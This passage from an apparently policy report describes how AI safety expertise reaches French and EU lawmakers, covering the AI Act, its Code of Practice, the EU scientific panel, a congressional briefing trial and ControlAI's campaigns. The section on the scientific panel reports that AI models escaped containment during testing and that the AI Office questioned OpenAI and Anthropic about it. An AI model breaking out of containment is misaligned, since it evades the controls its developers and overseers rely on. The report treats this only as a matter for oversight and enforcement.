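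CeSIA has gained a good deal of access for a young organisation. Grimonpont told OPECST that CeSIA teaches at the ENS and Sciences Po, that the European Commission has hired it to assess the risk of manipulation by AI, and that it helped to launch an international appeal for "red lines" that 12 Nobel laureates signed. *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, an issue of CeSIA's newsletter, criticised the New Delhi summit for agreeing on seven principles but no constraints. Another issue, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, advertised a post for a head of policy analysis and led with the finding that only 8 per cent of French people want to speed up AI, a figure that deputies could use.

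CeSIA's teaching may matter more than its newsletters, because it reaches future officials and researchers while they are still students. Scientific schools seem to play much of the role in AI that the school for civil servants played in economic policy. The ENS, for example, trained Villani and employs Ponce, and Bouverot chaired its board. Two other French groups, SaferAI and Pause IA, also work on severe risks. SaferAI works mainly on technical standards, while Pause IA campaigns mainly through public pressure.

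The large think tanks have better contacts among ministers and business leaders, and they cover AI as one subject among many. The Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024) called for a French AI authority two months before Bouverot and Aghion reported. INESIA is much weaker than an authority, so the institute got at most part of what it wanted. In June 2026 the Institut Jacques Delors, which specialises in European policy, published Barichella (2026), a study of how to keep humans in control of AI, in *Révolution des technologies de l'intelligence artificielle à l'horizon 2035*. An association of IT managers commissioned the study. French business will now pay for research on loss of control, although IT managers may be thinking of their companies' own systems rather than humanity's future.

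Some advice also comes from bodies that represent organised interests. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council brings together unions, employers and associations. In January 2025 it adopted an opinion on AI, *Pour une intelligence artificielle au service de l’intérêt général*, with Meyer and Tordeux Bitker (2025) as rapporteurs. The Council can send its opinions to parliament but has no vote on laws.

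These organisations have reached French lawmakers without the government's permission, which would have been less likely in the 1970s. But a seat at one hearing is worth much less than a seat on a commission that meets weekly for six months and reports to the president. No AI safety organisation had a seat on such a commission in 2024.

### When the state has a company to protect

France wants its own AI industry, and Mistral is the most prominent company in it. This goal affects the advice lawmakers hear. It helped put Mistral's chief executive on the 2024 commission. France also asked for lighter rules on general-purpose models during the EU's negotiations over the AI Act.

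The case for the policy is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. Soulié told OPECST that large French companies now ask which of their systems would stop working if somebody in the White House used a "kill switch". The worry is reasonable, since American export controls briefly cut off access to Anthropic's newest models in 2026. INESIA also needs people who know how to build large models in order to test them, and a country with no developers of its own has few such people. Aghion argued in 2024 that countries that stayed out of earlier technological revolutions ended up poorer and under foreign domination. If that happened to France, it would have little say over safety rules, including its own.

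The same people often promote the AI industry and judge its risks. Bacot told OPECST that his directorate, the DGE, supports AI companies, encourages other businesses to use AI and puts the EU's AI Act into practice. The DGE is also one of the two offices that steer INESIA, so if the institute found a serious danger in a Mistral model, it would answer partly to an office that had spent years helping Mistral grow. The other office, the SGDSN, is responsible for national security and offers some protection against this conflict of interest, but parliament has no way of knowing how the two would settle a disagreement.

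The commission's advice on open models shows how hard it is to separate members' commercial interests from their convictions. It recommended support for an open ecosystem of AI developers, partly because openness lets outsiders inspect models and find countermeasures to misuse. Two members' employers, Mistral and Meta, stood to benefit because they published the weights of many of their models at the time. But Gaël Varoquaux of Inria, who helped create one of the most widely used free software libraries for AI, had believed in openness for years, and the argument about inspection is a good one. The commission's summary says far less about the fact that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. A member who had studied severe risks would probably have raised this problem.

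National policy may also influence which risks seem relevant. At the 2026 hearing, several scientists recommended smaller, "frugal" models that need less data and energy. Sabatou asked, teasingly, whether this was an excuse for France's lack of money. They all denied it and gave sound scientific reasons. But if experts mostly study alternatives to the giant American models, lawmakers may see the dangers of those models as a foreign problem, even though French hospitals and ministries can use them as soon as they are released.

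Grimonpont answered that Europe should set the world's safety standards rather than try to match American spending. Taken literally, this would leave France dependent on foreign models, which few deputies of any party would accept. His proposal to attach safety conditions to public investment is easier to combine with industrial policy, because the state is already paying and can ask for something in return. Deputies vote on that money every autumn. The constitution forbids them to propose higher spending, but they could ask the government to report on the safety tests of the models it subsidises, which would cost almost nothing.

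## Where does outside expertise enter EU law-making on AI?

French deputies can ask for safety tests in return for subsidies, but the binding rules for Mistral's largest models come from Brussels. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks) in the EU, wherever the company is based. An AI safety expert in Paris or Berlin may therefore achieve more in Brussels than at home. It is hard to know whom to approach, because different people write the text at each stage and some of them don't work for any EU institution.

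### From first draft to technical standard

Only the Commission can propose EU laws, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains. Its officials usually consult the public before they draft, and they may appoint an expert group. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the 27 governments, can then each amend the proposal. In Parliament, the rapporteurs negotiate with a member from each of the other political groups. In the Council, national officials go through the text in meetings chaired by the country that holds the six-month presidency. Parliament and the Council then settle their differences with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues.

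| Stage | Who writes the text | What an expert can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | Commission officials | Join an expert group, answer the consultation, meet the responsible unit |
| Parliament | Rapporteurs, their counterparts in other groups, and assistants | Suggest amendments, speak at a hearing |
| Council | National officials | Brief a ministry at home or the country holding the presidency |
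| Trilogues | Small teams from all three institutions | Answer urgent questions from someone in the room |
| After adoption | The Commission, appointed experts, standards bodies | Help to write codes and standards, comment on drafts |

A recent revision of the AI Act shows how quickly these opportunities can pass. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 to simplify the rules. The European Parliament's rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, according to a committee report. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 and sent the file back for negotiation, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The negotiators reached a deal on 6 May, and the governments' representatives confirmed it a week later, according to the Council of the EU's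 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

The deal then returned to Parliament as a single compromise amendment. Two groups on the right tabled 14 other amendments, according to the Council of the EU, but any change would have reopened an agreement among three institutions. Experts had about four months to reach the rapporteurs before Parliament took its position. In the six weeks that followed, only people with a contact inside the negotiations could have much influence.

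The Commission also keeps some control over a proposal after publishing it. In 2025 it withdrew a draft law on liability for damage caused by AI, although Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat who was Parliament's rapporteur, wanted to keep it. Experts had spent years on that draft, and their work did not lead to a law.

Much of the detail in EU AI law is settled after the law is adopted. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, but it doesn't specify which tests they should run. Codes of practice, Commission guidelines, implementing rules and technical standards fill in these gaps. For example, the Future of Life Institute commented on one set of draft implementing rules in November 2026 (*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*). Few politicians read such drafts closely, so a precise comment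 may have more effect than a speech at a hearing.

Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, organise the work on European standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, counted 143 members of their joint AI committee in early 2025 and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies. Researchers can join too, but they need an employer who will pay for years of meetings.

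### Why the Commission needs outsiders

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluating these models had 36 people. Its staff have to understand how developers train models, which tests reveal dangerous abilities, and how a model might evade those tests. According to a recruitment notice (European Commission, 2025), the unit also develops test protocols, works with companies on compliance and represents the EU in international talks. Thirty-six people could not do all this without outside help.

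Until recently, EU officials also had little power to demand information from AI companies. When Anthropic's Mythos model raised concerns about cyberattacks, the company voluntarily offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to answer the AI Office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to models. The office now depends less on companies' goodwill, but it still needs people with the expertise to know what to ask for.

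### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. They included academics, campaigners, employees of Google, IBM and SAP, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds AI safety research. The group published ethics guidelines in April 2019 and policy recommendations two months later. The Commission took up the group's idea that rules should depend on the level of risk.

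Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained soon afterwards that the guidelines had lost their "red lines". He said he and others had drafted a list of unacceptable uses, including AI that people could no longer understand or control, and that members close to industry had objected to the term "red lines". The published guidelines use "critical concerns" instead, but they don't show who insisted on the change, so the claim about industry members depends on Metzinger's account.

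The Commission then consulted the public. It received 1,215 responses, including 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society and 152 from academic and research institutions. In April 2021 it proposed a law that adapted the EU's system for product safety. Its duties depended on an AI system's purpose, such as sorting job applications. The proposal contained no rules for models without a single purpose, such as one that could write poems, code and legal letters. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) notes that the proposal predates ChatGPT.

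Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute asked the Commission in August 2021 to cover general-purpose systems. That November, the Slovenian presidency of the Council added a clause that mainly exempted them. In spring 2022 the French presidency reversed this and proposed duties for systems that others could put to high-risk uses. EU governments unanimously adopted a version of that idea in December 2022. ChatGPT had come out less than a week earlier, too late to have prompted the clause.

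ChatGPT probably had more effect on Parliament, whose rapporteurs, Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoş Tudorache of Romania, were still negotiating over more than 3,000 amendments. On 11 May 2023 their committees voted to place new duties on the developers of foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many uses (Drake, Peets and Topol, 2023, *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*). Developers would have had to register their models with the EU and to find and reduce foreseeable risks, involving independent experts where appropriate. The full Parliament approved these duties in June.

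In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and published it in June 2023. Parliament's text did not treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, which was the outcome OpenAI wanted. The paper may not have caused this, since Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments and lawmakers may have had their own reasons.

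The safety campaigners' influence is just as hard to prove. They made their submission in 2021, before any government's text mentioned general-purpose systems. That timing is consistent with influence, but officials could also see for themselves what GPT-3 could do. The documents show more clearly that lawmakers and governments added the main duties on frontier developers after the Commission made its proposal. This contradicts the expectation, drawn from Campbell and Pedersen's theory, that the executive's first draft would already include such duties. Experts who missed the Commission's stage still had more than two and a half years to contribute.

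### France, Germany and Italy object

In November 2023, near the end of the trilogues, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, with no penalties at first. Researchers including Bengio publicly urged governments to keep the rules binding.

The paper shows what the three governments wanted, but not who persuaded them. Critics blamed Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha. The evidence that Mistral influenced France is fairly strong. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes President Macron as lobbying openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, which his former minister Cédric O advised. Mistral's chief executive argued publicly that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. It is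 less clear who persuaded the German government. Aleph Alpha had the same interest as Mistral, but so did German manufacturers who hoped to build on cheap models, and LAION, a German non-profit that supports open-source AI, had also lobbied.

The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the Commission can change without a new law.

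The three governments failed to keep the rules voluntary, but they won major concessions. Developers of free and open-source models were exempt from most of the documentation duties unless their models posed a systemic risk, and the threshold for systemic risk was high enough to exclude the French and German models of the time. The law also left the details to a code of practice, which companies could help shape.

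### Who wrote the Code of Practice

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited model developers, other companies, civil society, rightsholders, academics and independent experts to help write the code (European AI Office, *Call for expression of interest*, 2024). Independent experts could also apply to lead the work, and the office chose 13 of them as chairs and vice-chairs.

Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risks, with Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center as one of his vice-chairs. Matthias Samwald, a Vienna researcher, led the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, led the one on how companies govern themselves. The fourth group covered transparency and copyright, and its vice-chairs included Rishi Bommasani. People who take severe AI risks seriously were therefore well represented among those writing the text, whereas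 in London or Washington they would have been witnesses.

The participants met in the four groups for three rounds of drafting. According to the European Commission's notice of the opening session, they could comment during a meeting or in writing within two weeks. Two weeks is a short time for a small non-profit to respond to a long legal draft, but much less of a problem for a company with a legal department. The Commission put the number of participants at over 1,000 when it published the result, and at over 1,400 in its later Q&A about the final code.

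Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that this gave developers privileged access. The European Commission had announced the arrangement in the original invitation and promised to share the minutes with everyone. Its reason was that developers would have to follow the code. That justifies consulting them closely, but joint meetings would have let independent researchers challenge doubtful claims about cost or feasibility on the spot.

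The AI Office missed the 2 May 2025 deadline for the general-purpose AI code of practice. An official told Euronews (2025) that participants had asked for more time to comment. By then publishers had criticised the drafts over copyright, and large American technology companies had objected to them. The Commission received the final code on 10 July, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

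### What each side gained and lost

As the code was drafted, severe risks became more prominent and social harms became less prominent. The first draft, in November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on its main list of systemic risks. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks that companies only had to consider. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this made protection of fundamental rights optional. The final code requires companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, but it names only four risks that they must always assess.

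| Issue | Final code | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | AI safety researchers, more than rights groups |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators | Researchers gained the principle, companies the exceptions |
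| Responsibility inside the company | Named roles for managing risks, with enough money, staff and computing power | AI safety researchers |
| Publication | Full reports go to the AI Office; the public gets summaries, and only where they help to assess or reduce risks | Companies |
| Legal force | Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act are binding | Companies |

AI safety researchers did better on outside testing in the EU than in California, where Senator Wiener dropped compulsory audits from SB 53. But the EU's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator could become a large loophole, because few organisations have the skills to do the testing. The best way to narrow it would be to train and fund more evaluators.

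Companies could also refuse to sign the code. By mid-September 2025, 27 had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). Meta declined, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to comply, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

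The Code of Practice still needed interpretation after it was drafted. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is a legal study of a single commitment, on who inside a company answers for systemic risks. It distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that all this works. It also provides a detailed checklist and compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries. Experts on nuclear or aviation safety could contribute to this kind of work without having trained a model.

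### The scientific panel

The AI Act also created a permanent panel of independent scientists. The Commission asked for candidates in June 2025 and appointed 60 of them on 1 June 2026, for renewable two-year terms. More than 1,000 people had applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), where panel member Judith Simon is a professor. By then, the Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for ten months, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

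Members of the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts can't work for an AI developer or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. They must declare their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. No country can have more than three members, and at least 80 per cent must come from the EU and the associated countries of the European Free Trade Association (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). France and Germany each have three. Ten of the 60 members come from outside these countries, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI.

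The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, as chair, and Nicolas Moës, who previously ran the think tank The Future Society, as vice-chair. Four members had helped lead the Code of Practice. Raja Chatila, who sits on OPECST's scientific council in Paris, was also among the 52 experts of 2018. This continuity saves time, but it also means some members will advise on enforcing a text they wrote.

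The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning it can send to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to. British and American scientists can also warn their governments, but few have a legal procedure for doing so.

By late November 2026 the panel had held two regular meetings and one special one. The special meeting, on 9 October, covered models that had escaped control, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves AI, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. Members then supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they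 had changed in response.

The Commission mentions no qualified alert in its account of the November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, and doesn't identify which questions came from the panel. Still, outside experts had helped question two leading developers within six months of being appointed, which is quick by the standards of the Bundestag or the Commission itself.

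The requests may not lead to penalties, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release and the escapes happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. If the exemption applies, the panel's findings would be most useful as an argument for amending the law. But the panel advises the AI Office and national authorities and is not required to report to Parliament, so members of Parliament would have to invite its chair.

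### The advisory forum and other advisers

The advisory forum, a larger body, brings in organised interests. Its 174 members come from universities, civil society and industry, including small companies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). In November it elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as chair for its non-commercial members and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata as chair for its commercial members. A German parliamentary hearing balances interests in much the same way.

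The AI Act Advisory Forum has so far dealt mostly with its own organisation. At its second meeting it adopted rules of procedure, and members met in small groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents as possible subjects for future advice (European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). A group this large is better suited to showing who objects to a rule than to judging whether a test for loss of control works.

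The Commission also has a standing ethics group, which can start work on its own initiative. In November 2026, it published advice on governing AI for safety, security and human agency (Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*). The advice is too recent to have changed any law.

Experts outside these bodies can still write to politicians. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), Uuk summarises an open letter to the EU's heads of government from The Future Society, CeSIA and the Swiss group Pour Demain, with two members of the European Parliament among the supporters. The organisations ask for full enforcement and for enough public capacity to check what companies declare about computing power and test results. The second request is more useful because the Act's strictest duties depend partly on such declarations.

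### Working inside the AI Office

Experts who want daily influence can apply for a job at the AI Office. It had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's reply to a Polish member of Parliament. Published figures vary by date and by which units they include. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units together.

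The European Commission plans to hire about 40 more people for these two units during 2027, if the budget allows. It is looking for specialists in model evaluation, interpretability, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, as well as lawyers, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Candidates must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a multiple-choice test. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended up to six years.

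These conditions exclude many of the people the office needs. Transformer reported in 2025 that recent jobs there paid about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while leading AI companies could offer more than $1 million. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other offers while they waited. The British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical posts, and at least two of the AI Office's staff had moved there that year. McNamara, one of the rapporteurs for the 2026 revision, acknowledged that the salaries couldn't compete. Voss had asked for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone, nearly twice as many as they will have if the Commission fills all the new posts.

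A secondment avoids some of these problems, because the expert's own employer keeps paying them. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* sets out the usual conditions for a two-year post in the AI Office's innovation unit. The employer should be a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation, though the Commission may make exceptions for public agencies, universities and independent research institutes. Candidates need at least three years' experience and must apply through their country's mission to the EU, because the Commission ignores direct applications.

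These rules largely prevent the dispute that Horizon's fellowships caused in Washington. An AI company can't place its own employee in the AI Office this way, and a donor would find it much harder to place someone there. But governments decide whom to send, and a ministry with only two AI specialists may not want to lend one. A safety researcher's most practical route is probably through a university or a public institute such as Inria or the BSI. Some posts suit safety researchers well, such as one the European Commission advertised in 2026 for an expert on the cybersecurity of general-purpose models.

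### Parliament's own researchers

Members of the European Parliament have less help than the Commission. Each employs a few assistants, and the political groups have policy advisers. The European Parliamentary Research Service writes briefings for all members and answers their individual questions. It published a short paper on general-purpose AI in March 2023, two months before the committees agreed their rules for foundation models. Its autumn 2026 briefing on AI and crime, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, covers the problem of who is criminally responsible when an AI system causes harm without direct human input.

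The research service also supports STOA, Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, which dates from 1987. STOA is the EU's technology assessment office, but it works differently from those in Berlin and Paris. Members of Parliament choose its subjects, and outside researchers write most of the studies under contract. In 2020, for instance, two Italian legal scholars wrote a study for STOA on how the EU's data protection law applies to AI.

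An expert can bid for such a contract, offer STOA a speaker or send findings to the research service's writers. These routes help members understand a subject, but they are of little use when negotiators need an answer by the evening. Neither body tests models, and there is little sign that a study by either produced the rules for general-purpose AI. An expert who wants to influence a particular amendment would do better to contact the rapporteur's assistant.

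### How much companies spend, and what they know

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. They counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. These figures come from the EU's lobbying register and cover all digital policy. Nobody can calculate a total for AI from them, because organisations don't divide their spending by subject.

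A fair total for non-profits' lobbying spending is also hard to calculate. Commercial organisations declare their lobbying costs, while groups that don't represent commercial interests declare their whole budget, which can include research and public campaigns. Comparing the two figures would overstate how much non-profits spend on lobbying.

In 2023 senior Commission officials recorded 97 meetings on AI, according to Corporate Europe Observatory: 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with a research institution. In Parliament, about two thirds of members' recorded meetings on AI that year were with corporate interests. Corporate Europe Observatory opposes corporate lobbying, but it worked from the institutions' own published records. The figures support the expectation that companies would outnumber universities and think tanks, and they fit Daviter's finding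 that interest groups supply most of the EU's policy ideas, though they don't show whose wording lawmakers used.

The companies have a reasonable case for being involved. They run the largest training projects and know which tests are practical, how often they change a model after release, and which security measures would stop their staff from doing their jobs. A rule written without that knowledge could require a test that doesn't work or slow the repair of a dangerous flaw. But a developer also gains if officials believe an expensive safeguard is impossible. The AI Office can now ask for the evidence behind such a claim and have an independent scientist examine it, which it could not do when companies lobbied over the AI Act in 2022 and 2023.

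## What do trials and campaigns show about briefing lawmakers directly?

Records of lobbying meetings show whom officials and lawmakers see, but not whether a meeting changes what they do. To measure that, researchers have to compare lawmakers who received a briefing with similar lawmakers who did not. The strongest study of this kind took place in the US Congress and was not about AI.

### A randomised trial with 96 offices

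In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested a programme named the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. In 2019 they randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. In the treated group, a trained go-between met the aides who worked on children and families and asked about their goals and what evidence they needed. The programme then matched each office with a small team of researchers who knew the subject, and arranged meetings. The researchers could write short briefs, testify or comment on the text of a draft bill, but they did not lobby. The other offices received publicly available research material, so the trial compares direct contact with written material rather than with no information at all.

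Over six months the offices introduced 2,029 bills and resolutions. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those referred to research in some way. About 23 per cent more of the treated offices introduced at least one such bill. If the two groups were the same size, the difference is between 6 and 11 offices, depending on whether the figure is relative or in percentage points. Treated offices were no more likely to introduce bills on children and families in general, so the meetings seem to have affected the content of bills and not their number.

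Aides in the treated offices also rated research 7 per cent more valuable for understanding an issue. The meetings had no clear effect on how much the aides valued research for choosing a policy or for winning an argument.

Random assignment makes these results much more trustworthy than a campaign's account of its own success, and the two groups had behaved alike in the six months before the trial. But all 96 offices had agreed to take part, so the results may not apply to offices that ignore such invitations. The team was also evaluating its own programme. It counted a bill as using research even if the bill only called for a new study, and it measured which bills members introduced but did not track whether they became law.

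The approach has worked on other subjects. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023), written by the trial's leaders, reports similar results for substance abuse, human trafficking and state legislation. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes a further randomised trial on how state legislators use research in public statements.

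AI safety may still be a harder case, because its researchers have to describe a danger that has mostly not happened yet. Researchers who study families can draw on decades of work and can often tell an aide which programmes worked.

The trial also provides little evidence about other countries. In Britain, Germany or France, where the executive drafts most bills that pass, the same programme would need to either track amendments and questions to ministers instead of new bills, or brief officials instead of lawmakers.

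### Two parties, two sets of studies

How lawmakers receive a briefing may also depend on their party. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees, and 191,118 documents from 121 American think tanks with a clear political leaning. It matched their references to a database of scientific publications.

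Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents cited science about 196 more times in the following two-year Congress. If that pattern holds, committee documents should cite more science from January 2027, though not necessarily more about AI.

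The two sides also rarely cite the same work. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the cited papers appeared in documents from both, compared with the 12 to 13 per cent expected if party made no difference. A left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank that wrote about the minimum wage cited 62 papers between them and had only one in common. The left-leaning think tank cited work on who gains from a higher minimum wage, and the right-leaning one cited work on lost jobs. A follow-up study, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), looked at the papers that both sides cite. These made up 6.7 per cent of nearly 200,000 papers, according to Kellogg Insight, the business school's magazine.

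Trust is part of the explanation. Furnas and his co-authors surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around American government, such as congressional aides, officials and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96 per cent at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 per cent of Republicans.

A citation doesn't prove that anyone learned from the paper, since a writer can add it afterwards to support a position already taken. Furnas and colleagues also warn that Republicans who cite less science may not use less evidence overall, and that scientists, who mostly vote Democratic, may choose subjects that interest Democrats. Their sample leaves out centrist think tanks, which probably makes the gap between think tanks look larger than it is.

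In an AI briefing, a list of academic papers will probably help less in a Republican office than in a Democratic one. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial with state legislators in which the same material on childhood harm likewise affected the two parties differently. An account of a security breach, or testimony from a former company employee, may work more consistently across both parties than a literature review.

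### ControlAI's method

Researchers have not yet run a trial like Crowley's on AI safety briefings, but one organisation has taken much the same approach to lawmakers in each of four countries. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), asks lawmakers for a meeting, explains why many experts fear it could cause human extinction, and asks them to take a public position. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration's staff instead began by asking what each lawmaker's office needed, and made no request of their own.

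In Britain, lawmakers were asked to sign a short statement. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It calls on the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised, but doesn't call for a ban. A Labour MP who signed it would be supporting the party's own manifesto.

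The most detailed account of the results comes from the forum user lgonza and a co-author. The campaign began with no parliamentary contacts, and about 16 months later, by 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed. Roughly three of its 9 to 15 staff worked full-time on parliamentary work. They held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

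*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the campaign still had "more than 125" supporters in late July. Growth had already slowed by spring. A post by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, gives more than 110 supporters by January (Andrea, 2026), so the campaign gained perhaps eight a month in its first year and four or five a month after that. The lawmakers who were easiest to persuade may have signed first, or the staff may have moved on to legislation.

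Of the 125 lawmakers, 93 sat in Parliament at Westminster, split almost equally between MPs and peers, and the other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The assessment's figure for the campaign's reach, 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, seems to come from dividing all 125 by the membership of Westminster alone. Counting only the 93 at Westminster would give about 6.6 per cent.

A rate of one signature for every two briefings is still impressive, particularly compared with the results of ControlAI's other method, which is to give members of the public tools for writing to their representatives. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which the assessment credits with 5 to 10 signatures. That is at least a thousand emails per signature, although some of the emails may have helped to get a meeting.

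The evidence from other British campaigns is more mixed than the assessment's conclusion that ControlAI ranks at or near the top for speed. ControlAI gained about 70 parliamentarians a year at Westminster, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill. But the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, while ControlAI had fewer than 50 after 16 months. ControlAI arguably had the harder task, because the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a cause that most voters already supported.

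### The same campaign in four countries

ControlAI has since taken its method abroad. Andrea counted a total of 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026 and concluded that the approach could be repeated in other countries. The table uses the latest figures for each country, mostly from May 2026.

| | Staff on lawmakers | Time | Briefings | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About 3 | 16 months | More than 160 meetings | 125 signatories, two Lords debates, an amendment, a bill |
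| Canada | 1 | About 9 months | 100 lawmakers | Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, a campaign for a ban |
| United States | About 1.2 | About 9 months | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices | No count of supporters |
| Germany | 1 | Not published | No separate figure; more than 100 lawmakers together with Canada by March | No count of supporters |

The Canadian staff member met about 11 lawmakers a month, three times as many as each British colleague. This doesn't show that Canadian lawmakers are three times as receptive, because the British team was also following up earlier meetings, preparing debates and working on legislation. A new campaign can spend nearly all its time on introductions.

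In Washington, the briefings reached far more aides than members of Congress. This fits how Congress works, but an aide can't sign a public statement on a member's behalf. In Germany, a signature from one member of the Bundestag would matter less than the support of a parliamentary group's digital spokesperson. Signature counts would therefore be a poor way to compare the four countries, even if ControlAI published them.

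The best evidence that the method can work in other countries comes from Canada. ControlAI links its work there to a series of hearings at which Miotti testified, along with Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the AI researcher David Krueger. But most of those witnesses came from organisations that already wanted strict limits on AI. The hearings show that a campaign can bring its allies before a committee, but they are much weaker evidence that the committee agreed with them.

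### From a speech to a proposed ban

In Britain, where the campaign is oldest, some supporters have done much more than add their signatures. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, opened a short Lords debate on keeping advanced AI controllable and thanked ControlAI for helping with the speech, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). He asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban.

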